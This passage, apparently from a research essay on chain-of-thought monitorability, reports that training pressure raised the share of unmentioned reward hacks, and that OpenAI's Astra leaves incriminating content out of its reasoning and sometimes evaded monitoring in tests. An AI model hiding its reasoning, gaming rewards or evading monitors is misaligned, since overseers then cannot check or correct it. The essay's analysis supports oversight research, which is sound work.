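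A result from Google suggests the opposite. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small run in which training put pressure on the chain. The share of reward hacks that the chain didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The quoted passage doesn't describe a factual reward, so it doesn't test the reply either.

### Summaries and hidden chains

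All of these checks require reading the chain. As Yu and colleagues point out, a summary contains only selected claims, so it can help someone check an answer but can't show what happened in the steps it omits. If the provider shows no chain at all, an outside evaluator has to record most of the relevant UIPCA fields as unknown.

Answers are a poor substitute for the written reasoning. In a keyword search of his models' responses, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning chains but only 28.6% of answers, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of the mentions. He interprets the gap as suppression, though the answers are also much shorter and may omit the hint for that reason.

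A developer can still train on a chain of thought that it hides from users, since FSPO and FaithRL require only that the developer can read it. But outsiders can't check whether the training worked.

### Reasoning outside text

Some reasoning may never become text, not even text that only the developer can read. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, explains the technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once before writing the next. A looped transformer sends its internal signal through some of the same layers several times before writing the next token, so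 it can do more computation per token.

OpenAI disputed the report and denied that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was unintentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. But if Pachocki's figure is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, because GPT-4 could do little in a single step.

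Looping, which reuses a model's layers, also matters less than some coverage implied. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that it doesn't by itself suppress a written chain of reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as a larger model would.

The evidence that Astra's chains reveal less is firmer, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and took this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

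The trend probably won't depend on one design. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reported that models reason better without a written chain when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains, although they call their measures imperfect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between skill at predicting text and ability to reason without a chain.

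As a result, fewer intermediate claims may be written down for training to check. A model that could work out Shelley's age without writing out its reasoning might use the wrong birth year and answer 25, and FSPO and FaithRL would have no false sentence to penalize.
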